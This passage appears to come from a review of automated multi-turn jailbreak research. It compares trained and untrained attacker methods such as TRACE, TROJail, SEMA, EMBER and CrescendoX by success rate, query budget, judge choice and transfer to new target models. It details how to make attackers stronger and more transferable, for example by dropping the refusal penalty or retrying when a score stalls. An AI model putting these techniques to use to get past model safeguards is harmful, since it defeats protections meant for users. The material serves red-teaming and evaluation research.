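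The sum starts at the message's own turn, so a message shares in later progress but not in earlier progress.

Xiong and colleagues tested the rewards separately on Gemma 2 9B. Success rose from 65.4% with the outcome reward alone to 75.5% when they added the refusal-related reward, 70.4% with the relevance reward and 77.8% with both. The extra rewards helped less on the other models, adding about 5 points on Mistral 7B, 1 on Llama 3.1 8B and almost nothing on Qwen2.5 7B.

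Later tests in *Not All Turns Matter* cast more doubt on them. With one attempt per request, TROJail averaged 70.0% over three target models, slightly below plain GRPO's 72.4%.

TROJail was trained with a limit of five messages, but its performance kept improving when Xiong and colleagues allowed more, and levelled off at around seven or eight. It also used more messages on harder requests.

### TRACE: weighting each message

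TRACE turns the removal test into weights. For a successful conversation of $T$ messages, it removes each earlier exchange in turn and records how far the last reply's score drops. It standardises these drops within the conversation to get $z_t$, and gives message $t$ the weight

$$m_t = 0.6 + 0.4\,(T-1)\,\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s<T} e^{z_s}}$$

The last message always has a weight of 1, and the weights average 1. TRACE then multiplies the conversation's advantage by each message's weight.

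Suppose a successful Mars conversation has four messages, and removing each of the first three on its own lowers the score by 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Their weights are then 1.56, 0.73 and 0.70. The third message made no difference to the score but still gets 70% of the credit it would have had under plain GRPO. Such a cautious correction seems sensible because the removal test is rough.

For failed conversations, TRACE compares each message with those at the same stage of successful attacks on the same target model. It assigns more of the blame to a message that was unusually blunt or tame for that stage, or that had strayed from the request. To set the standard for "unusual", TRACE first needs a training run of plain GRPO against each target model. It also adds a small penalty for each message that the target refuses, and this penalty is larger early in the conversation.

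*Not All Turns Matter* added the parts one at a time and averaged success over three target models and three sets of requests:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Attacker before training | 29.0% |
| Plain GRPO | 72.4% |
| With weights for successful conversations | 77.5% |
| With weights for failed conversations as well | 81.6% |
| With refusal penalty as well | 85.0% |

Better credit added nearly 13 points in all, but plain GRPO had already added 43.

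The way training assigns credit may also affect how often attackers drift toward harmless messages. In failed conversations, attackers trained with plain GRPO often did this in the later turns, which the paper attributes to safety disclaimers in the replies. Attackers trained with TRACE did this much less, so training can apparently reduce a weakness that comes with reading replies.

TRACE's final training run covered 4,160 conversations. At 3.16 calls each, that is about 13,000 replies, far fewer than the roughly 245,000 estimated for SEMA. The TRACE count excludes its preliminary run.

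### What TRACE's transfer averages cover

The paper reports an in-distribution average for the models each attacker trained against and an out-of-distribution average for the others. These labels refer only to the target models, since the test requests come from different sets than the training requests. The columns for individual models below are averages over the three request sets:

| Training target | On Qwen2.5 7B | On GPT-oss-20B | On Llama 3.1 8B | In-distribution average | Out-of-distribution average |
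|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.94% | 42.86% | 41.25% | 90.94% | 42.05% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 86.53% | 80.08% | 57.37% | 80.08% | 71.95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.97% | 51.22% | 78.43% | 78.43% | 69.10% |
| GPT-oss-20B and Llama 3.1 8B | 89.60% | 84.29% | 87.41% | 85.85% | 89.60% |

The paper's own table swaps the two averages in the last row, but its text gives them correctly.

The out-of-distribution averages cover different target models, so the Qwen-trained attacker's deficit of nearly 30 points overstates how much worse it transfers. Its average covers the two harder targets, Llama and GPT-oss-20B. The other two single-target attackers' averages each cover one of these and Qwen, which every attacker in the table beats at least 86% of the time. The gaps are much smaller when attackers are compared on the same new target. The Qwen-trained attacker is about 8 points behind the Llama-trained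 one against GPT-oss-20B, and 16 points behind the GPT-oss-20B-trained one against Llama.

Training against Qwen also improved the attacker's success against two other models. Before training, it succeeded on about 21% of requests against GPT-oss-20B and 23% against Llama, and training roughly doubled both rates.

The attacker trained on both GPT-oss-20B and Llama has the highest out-of-distribution average, but that average covers only Qwen, where it beats the attackers trained on either model alone by about 3 points. Its results on closed models are better evidence of transfer. With one attempt per HarmBench request, it succeeded on 74.8% of requests against GPT-4o and 77.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

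### Weak training targets, rewards and reading replies

Removing TRACE's refusal penalty made its attackers much better at transferring to other models. Without the penalty, the success rate of an attacker trained against Qwen rose from 41.4% to 66.2% on GPT-oss-20B, though it fell from 92.1% to 88.5% on Qwen itself. An attacker trained against Gemma 3 27B improved even more on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 31.2% to 70.2%. The attackers read replies and trained against the same targets in both cases, so neither factor can explain these differences. With the penalty, an attacker seems to learn what one particular model refuses.

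The scores suggest the Qwen-trained attacker in the transfer table had this penalty. It is less clear whether the other two single-target attackers did, so the choice of training target may not fully explain even the smaller gaps.

Xiong and colleagues provide better evidence that weak training targets hurt transfer. TROJail's average success rate on new models was 84.6% after training on Gemma 2 9B, 82.2% after Llama 3.1 8B, 72.9% after Qwen2.5 7B and 55.9% after Mistral 7B, the easiest of the four to attack. These averages cover different sets of models, but the Mistral-trained attacker also does worst on shared targets. Against Llama, the Gemma-trained attacker succeeded on 66% of requests, the Qwen-trained one on 58% and the Mistral-trained one on 42%. *PsychJail* (2026), which trains an attacker to use persuasion, found nearly the same pattern, with averages on new models of 84.6% after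 training on Gemma, 84.3% after Llama and 57.2% after Mistral.

An attacker trained against an easy target probably learns little caution. In successful attacks on Qwen, a safety filter labelled 56% of third messages unsafe, compared with 18% in successful attacks on GPT-oss-20B. GPT-oss-20B, the harder target, will often refuse an attacker that has learned to be as direct as the one used on Qwen.

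DialTree complicates this explanation. It trained only against Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but succeeded on 71% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4 and 53.5% against GPT-oss-20B. The small model wasn't necessarily an easy target, since about 60% of DialTree's early training conversations failed. The tree can't be the main reason for the transfer, because plain GRPO in a smaller version of the same set-up still averaged about 69% success on ten new models. DialTree's larger attacker probably helped. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with a 3B model, closer in size to those behind TROJail and TRACE, average success on three new models fell from 78.5% to 64.5%.

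Little evidence suggests that reading replies itself harms transfer. SEMA, which reads none, also transferred better after training against a stronger model. The closest comparison comes from *MJ*, whose attacker reads replies. *MJ* trained this attacker and its own reproduction of SEMA against Llama 3.1 8B, then scored only the last reply. The two did about equally well on Llama, at 71.4% for MJ and 71.1% for SEMA, but averaged 57.2% and 43.9% on four other models.

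This comparison also changes the attacker's training method, and the reproduction may understate SEMA's performance. The reproduction never succeeded against GPT-oss-20B on HarmBench, while Feng and colleagues reported a 39.0% success rate with the same classifier. MJ's success rate there was only 1.2%. After training against GPT-oss-20B itself, versions of MJ succeeded on 88% to 96% of requests against that model and on more than 95% against the other four. In these tests, MJ had three attempts per request, and success at any turn counted.

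## MT-JailBench: five attacks compared on equal budgets

The comparisons so far used different judges, attacker models and numbers of attempts for different attacks, so it is hard to tell which design works better. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks inside one program, MT-JailBench. All five use the same attacker model, Qwen2.5 32B with no special training, on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with the same limits on how much they can try.

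### Five attacks built from the same parts

MT-JailBench divides an attack into five parts: a strategy, a writer, a judge, a repair module, and flow control. The strategy sets the general approach, such as a persona or an order of topics, and flow control determines what happens after each reply.

The writer can be adaptive (closed-loop) or planned (open-loop). The five attacks compare like this, with ActorAttack under its later name, ActorBreaker:

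| Attack | Writer | When it retries a message | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | adaptive | after a refusal | five-point scale |
| X-Teaming | adaptive | unless the score beats the best so far | five-point scale |
| Chain of Attack | planned | when replies stop getting closer to the request | yes or no |
| Foot-In-The-Door | planned | after a refusal | yes or no |
| ActorBreaker | planned | after a refusal | five-point scale |

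Every attack in MT-JailBench reads replies to some extent, since even the three planned attacks are hybrids rather than pure scripts. The benchmark's results are therefore about how much of an attack to write in advance.

MT-JailBench uses a stricter retry rule for X-Teaming than Rahman and colleagues' paper does, because an unchanged score no longer counts as progress. This should catch much of the drift that the original rule missed.

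### Two budgets and three judges

Zhang and colleagues measure budgets in interactions. One interaction is a message to the target model, its reply, and the judging and decisions around them. With the large budget, each attack gets up to 50 interactions and is set up roughly as in its own paper, so X-Teaming gets ten outlines and ActorBreaker gets five chains of questions. With the small budget, each attack gets one plan, at most 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations last at most five turns with either budget.

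Each attack normally checks its own success with the judge in the table above. Zhang and colleagues also counted successes more strictly, requiring the five-point judge and both yes-or-no judges to agree. All three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three different models would be.

The table below averages the published results over four target models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B.

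| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo (adaptive) | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| X-Teaming (adaptive) | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Chain of Attack (planned) | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door (planned) | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| ActorBreaker (planned) | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

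Two planned attacks rank highest when each attack has the large budget and its own judge, which is roughly how its own paper might present it. When the budget and judge are both controlled, the two adaptive attacks lead, and Crescendo moves from fourth place to first.

Crescendo's lead over X-Teaming is too small to mean much. Crescendo did better on three of the four models, but on GPT-5 X-Teaming succeeded on 25.2% of requests and Crescendo on 18.3%, a difference of 11 requests. The gap between the two designs is also narrower on GPT-5, where the planned attacks succeeded on 7.6% to 11.3% of requests.

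### What the budget changes

The smaller budget hurt some attacks far more than others. On GPT-5, with each attack using its own judge, Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, X-Teaming from 56.6% to 31.8% and ActorBreaker from 35.2% to 15.1%. Foot-In-The-Door lost about six points, and Crescendo went from 24.1% to 24.8%, a difference of one request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that success rates partly measure how much searching an attack was allowed to do. That seems right, but Crescendo's steadiness partly results from the set-up. The large budget let X-Teaming and ActorBreaker start again with a new plan, while Crescendo only got more retries after refusals. If the target model kept giving harmless answers without refusing, Crescendo would stop after five turns, leaving most of the 50 interactions unused. In its original tests, Crescendo's success rate rose considerably when it could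 start ten separate conversations per request.

Another experiment in MT-JailBench supports this. Zhang and colleagues ran attacks 15 times, dropping each request once it succeeded, and compared the prompt writers from Crescendo and X-Teaming under the same repair and flow-control rules. X-Teaming's writer used a new outline each time, while Crescendo's kept the same strategy and relied on random variation in the attacker model's output. Their final success rates were similar, and Crescendo's writer succeeded mostly in the first few runs, so Crescendo does benefit from restarting.

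The outlines also added little variety. X-Teaming's opening messages varied slightly more from run to run than Crescendo's, but the two attacks' whole conversations varied about equally. Conversations that open differently may become similar because they all lead to the same request.

The budgets weren't perfectly equal either. Chain of Attack calls the target model a second time at each turn, and Foot-In-The-Door checks whether its opening message gets refused, but neither step seems to count as a separate interaction. Both omissions favour planned attacks, so they can't explain why the adaptive ones lead under the stricter judging.

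Budgets can also affect comparisons of attacks that send a single message at a time. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared such attacks in *Fair ASR*, counting every call to the target model. One of them, TAP, uses earlier replies to choose which candidate prompts to develop. Another, Best-of-N, makes random changes to the request and uses the replies only to check whether it has succeeded. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100.

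One would expect this pattern if feedback mainly saves attempts, but it doesn't hold everywhere. On GPT-4o, TAP was still ahead after 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%. He et al. recommend reporting success at every budget instead of picking one, which would help with multi-turn attacks too.

### What the judge changes

Reducing the budget alone did not give the adaptive attacks the highest success rates. With 10 interactions and each attack scored by its own judge, Foot-In-The-Door and Chain of Attack still had the highest average success rates, at 81.5% and 68.4%. Requiring three judges to agree cut these to 19.2% and 32.7%, while Crescendo's fell by only 10 points and X-Teaming's by about 9.

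Most of this difference comes from how lenient the judges are. The five-point judge gives its top score only when the reply does exactly what the request asked. The two yes-or-no judges are more lenient, but their verdicts sometimes differ. On Foot-In-The-Door's conversations, Chain of Attack's judge counted fewer than half as many successes as Foot-In-The-Door's own judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed alongside an attack may fit it too closely and inflate its results.

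However, the stricter count is unfair to these two attacks in one way. An attack stops when its own judge reports success, even if it has messages left to send. In the Mars case, a program with a lenient judge could stop at "sources may differ" because its judge accepts that as a withdrawal. A stricter judge would then mark the conversation as a failure, although the program might have got a real withdrawal if it had continued.

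Crescendo and X-Teaming had less of this problem because they used the five-point judge during the attack. Foot-In-The-Door's results suggest the effect may be large. Its three-judge average was 19.5% with 50 interactions and 19.2% with 10, as one would expect if its own judge had ended most conversations early and left the extra budget unused. A fairer test would rerun all five attacks with the same judge from the start.

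ActorBreaker gives some idea of the result, because it also uses the five-point judge. Scored by that judge alone, with the small budget, it averaged 23.8%, compared with 58.8% for Crescendo and 54.5% for X-Teaming. At least one planned attack is therefore clearly weaker for reasons other than the judge, although ActorBreaker was limited to a single chain of questions and normally tries several.

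### Swapping the parts

Because the parts are interchangeable, Zhang and colleagues could test them separately. They started with Crescendo and replaced its writer with the writer from each of the other attacks, keeping everything else the same. They then did the same with the repair module and with flow control, keeping the best combination at each stage. GPT-4o was the only target model in these tests, and the limit was 20 interactions.

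Changing the writer made the most difference, and every replacement was substantially worse than Crescendo's own writer. Changing repair or flow control had moderate effects, and some of those replacements helped.

This test avoids the early-stopping problem because the judge stays the same, but it puts the planned writers at another disadvantage. Crescendo's flow control retries only after a refusal. If the chatbot drifts into explaining how astronomers define a moon, Crescendo's writer can steer the conversation back in its next message. A planned writer's next message is already fixed, and the flow control doesn't retry because the chatbot hasn't refused. Chain of Attack was designed to catch such replies with its similarity scores, but it ran without them in this test.

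In their survey, Li and colleagues tested whether multi-turn attacks work because they send more text and more queries. They found evidence that how an attack organises its request across the conversation matters more than matched increases in context length or number of queries. This fits with the large effect of the writer and suggests that a well-organised plan could also do well.

### CrescendoX

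The best combination used Crescendo's writer with X-Teaming's repair module and flow control. Zhang and colleagues call it CrescendoX and tested it on 21 models, with up to 20 interactions and the five-point judge. It beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of the models. On average across all 21, it succeeded on 71% of requests, compared with 55% for Crescendo and 51% for X-Teaming.

| Target model | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
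|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.4% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.9% | 64.8% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0.6% |

The two exceptions are the Claude models, where Crescendo did better by ten requests on one and five on the other. Those margins are small enough to be due to chance, as is the one-request win on Gemini 3 Pro. The larger gains are much more convincing, especially because they appear on models from several companies.

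CrescendoX and Crescendo use the same writer and both read every reply, so the comparison shows that an attack can gain a lot by using the same feedback differently. After a harmless answer, Crescendo writes its next message, whereas CrescendoX first tries the current message again if the score hasn't improved.

CrescendoX also uses more of its budget. Its five turns with three retries each add up to exactly 20 interactions, and it can use all of them on a target model that never refuses, where Crescendo would use only five. The two attacks had the same limit, but CrescendoX probably sent far more messages, which must account for some of its gain.

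Three existing defences did little to stop CrescendoX. Zhang and colleagues tested two that process the model's inputs or outputs and one that monitors the whole conversation. On Llama 3 70B, CrescendoX succeeded on 79% to 84% of requests with a defence in place, compared with 89% without one. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 80% to 86% with a defence and 84% without.

### Does adaptive writing explain the lead?

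Zhang and colleagues say only that the higher success rates of the two adaptive writers "may reflect better incorporation of the target model's responses". Their swaps replaced whole writers, and Crescendo's writer differs from Chain of Attack's in its instructions and examples as well as in whether it reads replies, so any of these could explain the difference in success rates.

A direct test would use the same writer in two versions, with instructions as similar as possible. In the Mars case, the writer would write all five messages before the conversation in one version, and one at a time during the conversation in the other. MT-JailBench already has separate modes for planned and adaptive writing, so the test looks feasible, but Zhang and colleagues did not run it. The instructions would need some changes, since Crescendo's writer normally refers to what the chatbot has just said.

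MT-JailBench also did not include a trained attacker that writes scripts, such as SEMA. This is a serious omission because scripts vary widely in quality. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, neither SEMA nor ActorAttack used any replies, but SEMA's average on HarmBench was 65 points higher. That gap is much wider than any between the adaptive and planned attacks in MT-JailBench with both controls. The weak results of three untrained planners are therefore little evidence of how a trained one would do.

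### Crescendo live and replayed

Both papers tested these five attacks against GPT-4o on the same 159 HarmBench requests. In MT-JailBench the attacks ran live, while Feng and colleagues sent messages prepared beforehand, mostly taken from conversations with another model. The live results below are for the small budget.

| Attack | Prepared messages, HarmBench classifier | Prepared messages, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Live, three judges |
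|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 45.9% | 32.1% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 42.1% | 34.6% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 15.1% | 13.2% | 44.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 13.2% | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| ActorAttack / ActorBreaker | 9.0% | 5.1% | 19.5% |

Crescendo did 21 points better live by one comparison and 35 by the other. It is tempting to treat this as the value of reading replies, but too much else changed:

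- The judges were different, and the two used for the replayed messages already disagree by 14 points.
- Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the attacker, while Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B.
- The live attack could retry refused messages and stop at the first success. The replayed one had a single attempt, and only its last reply counted.

In the SEMA-Auto tests, Crescendo did slightly worse live than in replay. This is also evidence against a large replay effect, although the live and replay tests differed in other ways too.

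The attacks' ranking may be more informative than the size of the gain. By the HarmBench classifier, the two adaptive attacks averaged 64% live and the three planned ones 27%, a gap of 36 points. With prepared messages, when none of the five could respond to GPT-4o's new replies, the averages were 44% and 12%, so the adaptive attacks still led by 32 points.

Much of that lead, then, probably comes from the messages themselves. They may be better because Crescendo and X-Teaming give their attacker models better instructions, or because a real conversation, even with another model, helps an attacker model write messages that fit together. Some of the attacks in Feng and colleagues' tests used different attacker models, but Crescendo led Foot-In-The-Door by 33 points even though both used GPT-4o-mini and practised on GPT-4.1-mini.

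However, writing messages turn by turn doesn't guarantee that they will be effective. GOAT, another adaptive attack, used the same attacker model and practice model as Crescendo, but its replayed messages succeeded on only 6.3% of requests.

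## Google DeepMind's comparison of success rates and query budgets

MT-JailBench limited how many messages each attack could send, but none of its attackers needed training. A trained attacker may use thousands of the target model's replies before its first real attack, so a fair comparison has to count those too. In their December 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Huang and colleagues plotted success rates against the number of distinct queries each method sent to the target model, including queries during training.

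### Three ways to learn about a target

One of the three families of methods from the first section uses only prior knowledge and needs no queries. A person writes the test cases, or a language model writes them from a description of the goal, and every target model gets the same ones.

The second family learns from past interactions. Huang and colleagues took their version from *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). The target model answers many ordinary prompts, and a second model learns to predict each prompt from the reply. In the Mars case, the tester would give the second model a reply in which the chatbot admits a mistake about the moons, and the second model would write what a user might have said just before. Huang and colleagues trained one such attacker per target model, using 140,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection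 of real users' chats with ChatGPT.

The third family learns from live interactions, in which the attacker sends its own messages and training rewards the ones that work. If $x$ is a message, $M(x)$ the target model's reply, $X$ the collection of ordinary prompts and $R$ the reward, the two kinds of training aim for

$$\text{past: } \max_A\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\big[\log A(x \mid M(x))\big] \qquad \text{live: } \max_A\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\big[R(x, M(x))\big]$$

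where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. In the first, the messages come from other people, and few of them may have anything to do with the tester's goal. In the second, they come from the attacker $A$ itself, so every query tests something it might actually send.

### EMBER

Huang and colleagues call their live method EMBER. The attacker is Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and training goes like this:

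1. The attacker receives the goal and, for some tasks, the start of a conversation. It writes 32 versions of the next message, naming a strategy before each one.
2. The target model answers each version. In the one-message version of EMBER, the conversation ends there.
3. In the two-message version, the attacker reads each reply and writes one more message, which the target model also answers.
4. A variant of GRPO makes the more successful messages more likely. In a two-message conversation, both messages get the same advantage.

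The attacker branches only at its first message, so a second message doubles the number of queries instead of multiplying it by 32. Early versions tended to send the same message twice, so Huang and colleagues added a penalty for overlapping wording.

In a test on Mistral 7B, naming a strategy first raised success from about 40% to almost 80%. Giving the attacker examples of strategies added nothing. A larger attacker didn't help either. With one message, Qwen3 8B averaged 49% success over three target models, compared with 52% for Qwen3 4B.

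### The tasks and the results

Two of the three tasks are harmless. Self-affirmation, the task behind the Mars example, uses 73 cases from *MT-Bench-101*, a benchmark by Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024). Each case opens with a question and a correct answer.

The second task, inference memory, comes from *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) and tests whether the target model fails to account for something the user told it earlier. In one example, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes. The target model fails if a recipe contains nuts. Huang and colleagues kept 20 of the 113 cases, and EMBER had to find its own follow-up questions.

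For jailbreaking, the attacker tries to make the target model produce or endorse the content of 574 harmful statements from AdvBench. Earlier sections used AdvBench's 520 requests instead, so their success rates aren't comparable with the ones here.

The table averages the published results over five target models: Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 at 8B, 14B and 32B.

| Method | Self-affirmation | Inference memory | Jailbreaking |
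|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark cases | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted but untrained | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Trained on past interactions | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| EMBER, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| EMBER, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

The paper's headline averages for live learning are 45%, 19% and 77%. These match the results of using the better version of EMBER for each target model, so a tester who wanted the same results would have to train both versions.

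Training on live replies clearly explains EMBER's success on self-affirmation and jailbreaking. An untrained Qwen3 4B, the same model as EMBER's attacker and given the same instructions, almost never succeeded. EMBER was tested on the same 73 self-affirmation cases it trained on, which would be a serious problem if it had only memorised a message for each. But attackers trained on a single case succeeded on about 30% of the full set on average, though the rate varied widely depending on the case.

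The phrase matching used to score self-affirmation is less reassuring. In one published example of a successful attack, Llama 3.1 8B writes that it made a mistake about the speed of a search algorithm, then repeats its original answer with some errors added. A chatbot that apologised but repeated its correct answer that Mars has two moons would presumably also count as a successful attack.

Inference memory is the exception to EMBER's lead. On the three smallest target models, the fixed cases found failures 40%, 40% and 35% of the time, compared with 20% to 25% for two-message EMBER. EMBER did better only on the two larger Qwen3 models, with rates of 13% and 16% against 5% for the fixed cases, or one failure in 20 cases. The paper's summary says fixed tests find few or no failures, which isn't true of this task.

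The attacker trained on past interactions never succeeded at inference memory, possibly because a dessert recipe containing nuts looks like any other helpful reply. An attacker working backwards from the recipe would probably infer that the user asked for a dessert with nuts, not that the user had mentioned an allergy and the chatbot forgot.

### How fixed tests age

Mistral 7B v0.3 failed 20.6% of the self-affirmation cases from MT-Bench-101, released in February 2024. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B failed none, and Qwen3 32B failed one. EMBER started from the same questions and got Llama 3.1 8B to admit a mistake about half the time, so the low failure rates on the original cases don't show that the newer models had learned to stand by a correct answer.

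The benchmark's messages are rather polite. About 85% follow one of three patterns that express mild doubt and suggest another answer, much like saying "I thought Mars had three moons." Against Llama, one-message EMBER settled on telling the chatbot flatly that it was wrong and demanding that it admit this. The newer model gave in to this demand, although it resisted the benchmark's milder doubts.

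These tests probably become outdated sooner because of how developers build them. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write the cases and kept only those that all five human reviewers approved. They also fixed the earlier replies in each conversation, so the test can't follow up on anything a new model says. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a case only if at least three of six leading models failed it. This selects for the weaknesses of those six models, which later models may not share.

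Scores on MultiChallenge have also risen, though models still have room to improve. The best model in the original paper averaged 41.4% over the benchmark's four categories. By spring 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *MultiChallenge*, was 75.5%. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, reported 82% for Gemini 3 Pro on inference memory alone. Scale had revised 54 tasks and changed the judge in the meantime, so some of the rise may come from changes to the test.

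The problem extends beyond conversations. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half could no longer reliably separate the best models, with older benchmarks more often affected. Keeping the test data private didn't seem to help, but this is only weak evidence that leaked answers aren't the main cause, because just four of the benchmarks were private. Tests that experts wrote or checked lasted longer.

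A record of which attacks worked in the past can go out of date too. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) ranks 30 existing attacks by their past success rates and tries them in that order. Against GPT-5.2, the top-ranked attack succeeded on 36% of requests and at least one of the top five succeeded on 77%, so this ranking is far more useful than an untrained model's guesses. When the researchers added defences, the ranking became less reliable and feedback from earlier requests became more valuable. That feedback only changes which attack is tried first on the next request, not the messages within a conversation.

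A benchmark becomes less effective against newer models because nobody rewrites it for each one, not because its messages were written in advance. SEMA also sends fixed scripts, but they worked far better on newer models after its developers retrained it against those models.

### What the queries cost, and who can share them

Huang and colleagues say EMBER needs a few thousand queries per task. Their training settings give a rough check, since each pass through the cases produces 32 conversations per case:

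| Task | Cases | Passes | Queries, one message | Queries, two messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-affirmation | 73 | 3 | 7,008 | 14,016 |
| Inference memory | 20 | 3 | 1,920 | 3,840 |
| Jailbreaking | 574 | 1 | 18,368 | 36,736 |

These totals are upper limits, because Huang and colleagues count identical queries only once, and a shorter run may work nearly as well. Even so, a full jailbreaking run probably takes more than a few thousand queries. The totals cover only training; a later section counts the calls each attack makes when it is used.

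On some tasks, the queries also return more than text. For self-affirmation, EMBER's reward depends on the probability the target model assigns to the words "I made a mistake", even if it doesn't write them. This lets the attacker learn from near misses. A tester who sees only the chatbot's replies can't measure this probability and might need many more queries. The inference-memory reward uses only the text of the reply.

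Learning from past interactions costs far more at the start. Huang and colleagues put its dataset at 10 to 100 times the size of EMBER's. The advantage is that the same 140,000 conversations can serve any number of objectives, while EMBER needs a new training run for each. If a run takes $c$ queries, the two methods cost the same when the number of objectives is

$$n = \frac{140{,}000}{c}$$

With the one-message figures above, that is about 20 objectives at the query count for self-affirmation, 73 at that for inference memory and 8 at that for jailbreaking. Huang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that sharing may be worthwhile above roughly 100 objectives, which would correspond to 1,400 queries per run.

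Needing less training per objective is useful only if the attacker works. On self-affirmation, the shared attacker would need about ten attempts per success, and EMBER between two and three. On inference memory, the shared attacker never succeeded, so spreading its training budget over more objectives wouldn't help. Like EMBER, it also has to collect new replies for every new target model.

Huang and colleagues also say that the effort of live learning can't be shared across goals. This seems too strong, because their own jailbreaking attacker trained on 574 different statements in a single run. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues first train an attacker by working backwards from past replies, then let it practise on the target model with many goals at once. The finished attacker succeeded on every request in a subset of AdvBench against Llama 3.1 8B, so one attacker can evidently handle many similar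 goals. It is less clear whether it could also learn to make a chatbot forget an allergy, since the past-interaction attacker had a success rate of zero on that task.

EMBER also tends to find one kind of message that works and use it almost every time, while the attacker trained on past interactions writes more varied messages. A tester who wants to know how many different weaknesses a model has would therefore learn less from EMBER than its high success rate suggests. Training several attackers on different cases produces more variety, but each attacker needs its own queries.

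### Why two messages did worse than one

On most target models, jailbreaking worked much better with one message than with two:

| Target model | One message | Two messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.1% | 28.3% |

Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why extra messages can hurt. First, when a conversation succeeds, extra messages make it harder to tell which one earned the reward (the credit problem from the DialTree section). Second, an untrained model usually tries to get the behaviour immediately. It rarely starts by leading the conversation somewhere else, so training has few examples of that approach to reinforce.

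The second reason fits the paper's report that Qwen3 4B could usually play the user for only two messages before it went back to answering like an assistant. EMBER starts reinforcement learning directly from this model, whereas SEMA first trains its attacker to write well-formed multi-turn scripts. This extra training may be why Feng and colleagues saw success rise with up to seven messages.

Even with EMBER, the drop didn't always occur. Two messages did better than one on inference memory against all five target models, and on self-affirmation against three of them. An extra message probably helps with inference memory because it puts more text between the user's preference and the request that tests it.

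The results also don't show that reading replies caused the drop. The one-message jailbreaking attacker has no reply to read, so it is both open-loop and closed-loop, as in the first section's case of $T=1$. The two-message attacker reads one reply, but it also has to write a second message and learn from a longer conversation. Huang and colleagues didn't test a version that writes both messages in advance, which would separate these effects. They also didn't test an untrained model that reads each reply, which is the design closest to Crescendo.

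So their results strongly support learning from live replies during training, but provide very little evidence about reading them during an attack. The two can work well together. SEMA-Auto does both, and on AdvBench requests against DeepSeek-V4-Flash it scored 32 points higher than the best of the other reply-reading attacks that Feng and colleagues tested.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker that has to be retrained for every target model needs more queries, so transfer affects the query budget too. Huang and colleagues tested transfer on self-affirmation, with attackers trained against Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The Llama-trained attacker transferred best and the Mistral-trained one worst, the reverse of their ranking against their own training targets. Three attackers are a small sample, but TROJail and PsychJail also transferred worst when trained against Mistral.

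EMBER's messages fit the earlier explanation that an attacker learns little from an easy target. Against Mistral, the one-message version learned just to state a wrong answer as fact, which often worked.

Huang and colleagues think transfer depends more on properties of the target models, such as their training data, than on the attack method. They tested transfer only for EMBER, so they can't compare methods. The TRACE results are evidence against their view, because removing the refusal penalty improved transfer while the training target stayed the same.

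## Replaying successful conversations as fixed scripts

After a successful closed-loop attack, a tester can resend the same messages as a fixed script. If the script still works when the target model replies differently, the tester needs feedback to find the messages but not to reuse them. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) studied such replays in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* and measured how many of the early messages a tester can remove without making the script fail.

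### Finding the shortest script that works

For a successful conversation, the procedure goes like this:

1. Record the judge's score for the last reply.
2. Send only the last message, word for word, in a new conversation, and score the target model's new reply.
3. Do the same with the last two messages, the last three, and so on up to the complete list. The target model writes new replies each time.
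4. Find the shortest list that regains the original score, within a small tolerance.

If a conversation of $T$ messages scored $v$, its last $k$ messages score $\tilde v_k$ on replay, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, then the effective horizon $H$ and the ratio that Wei and colleagues report are

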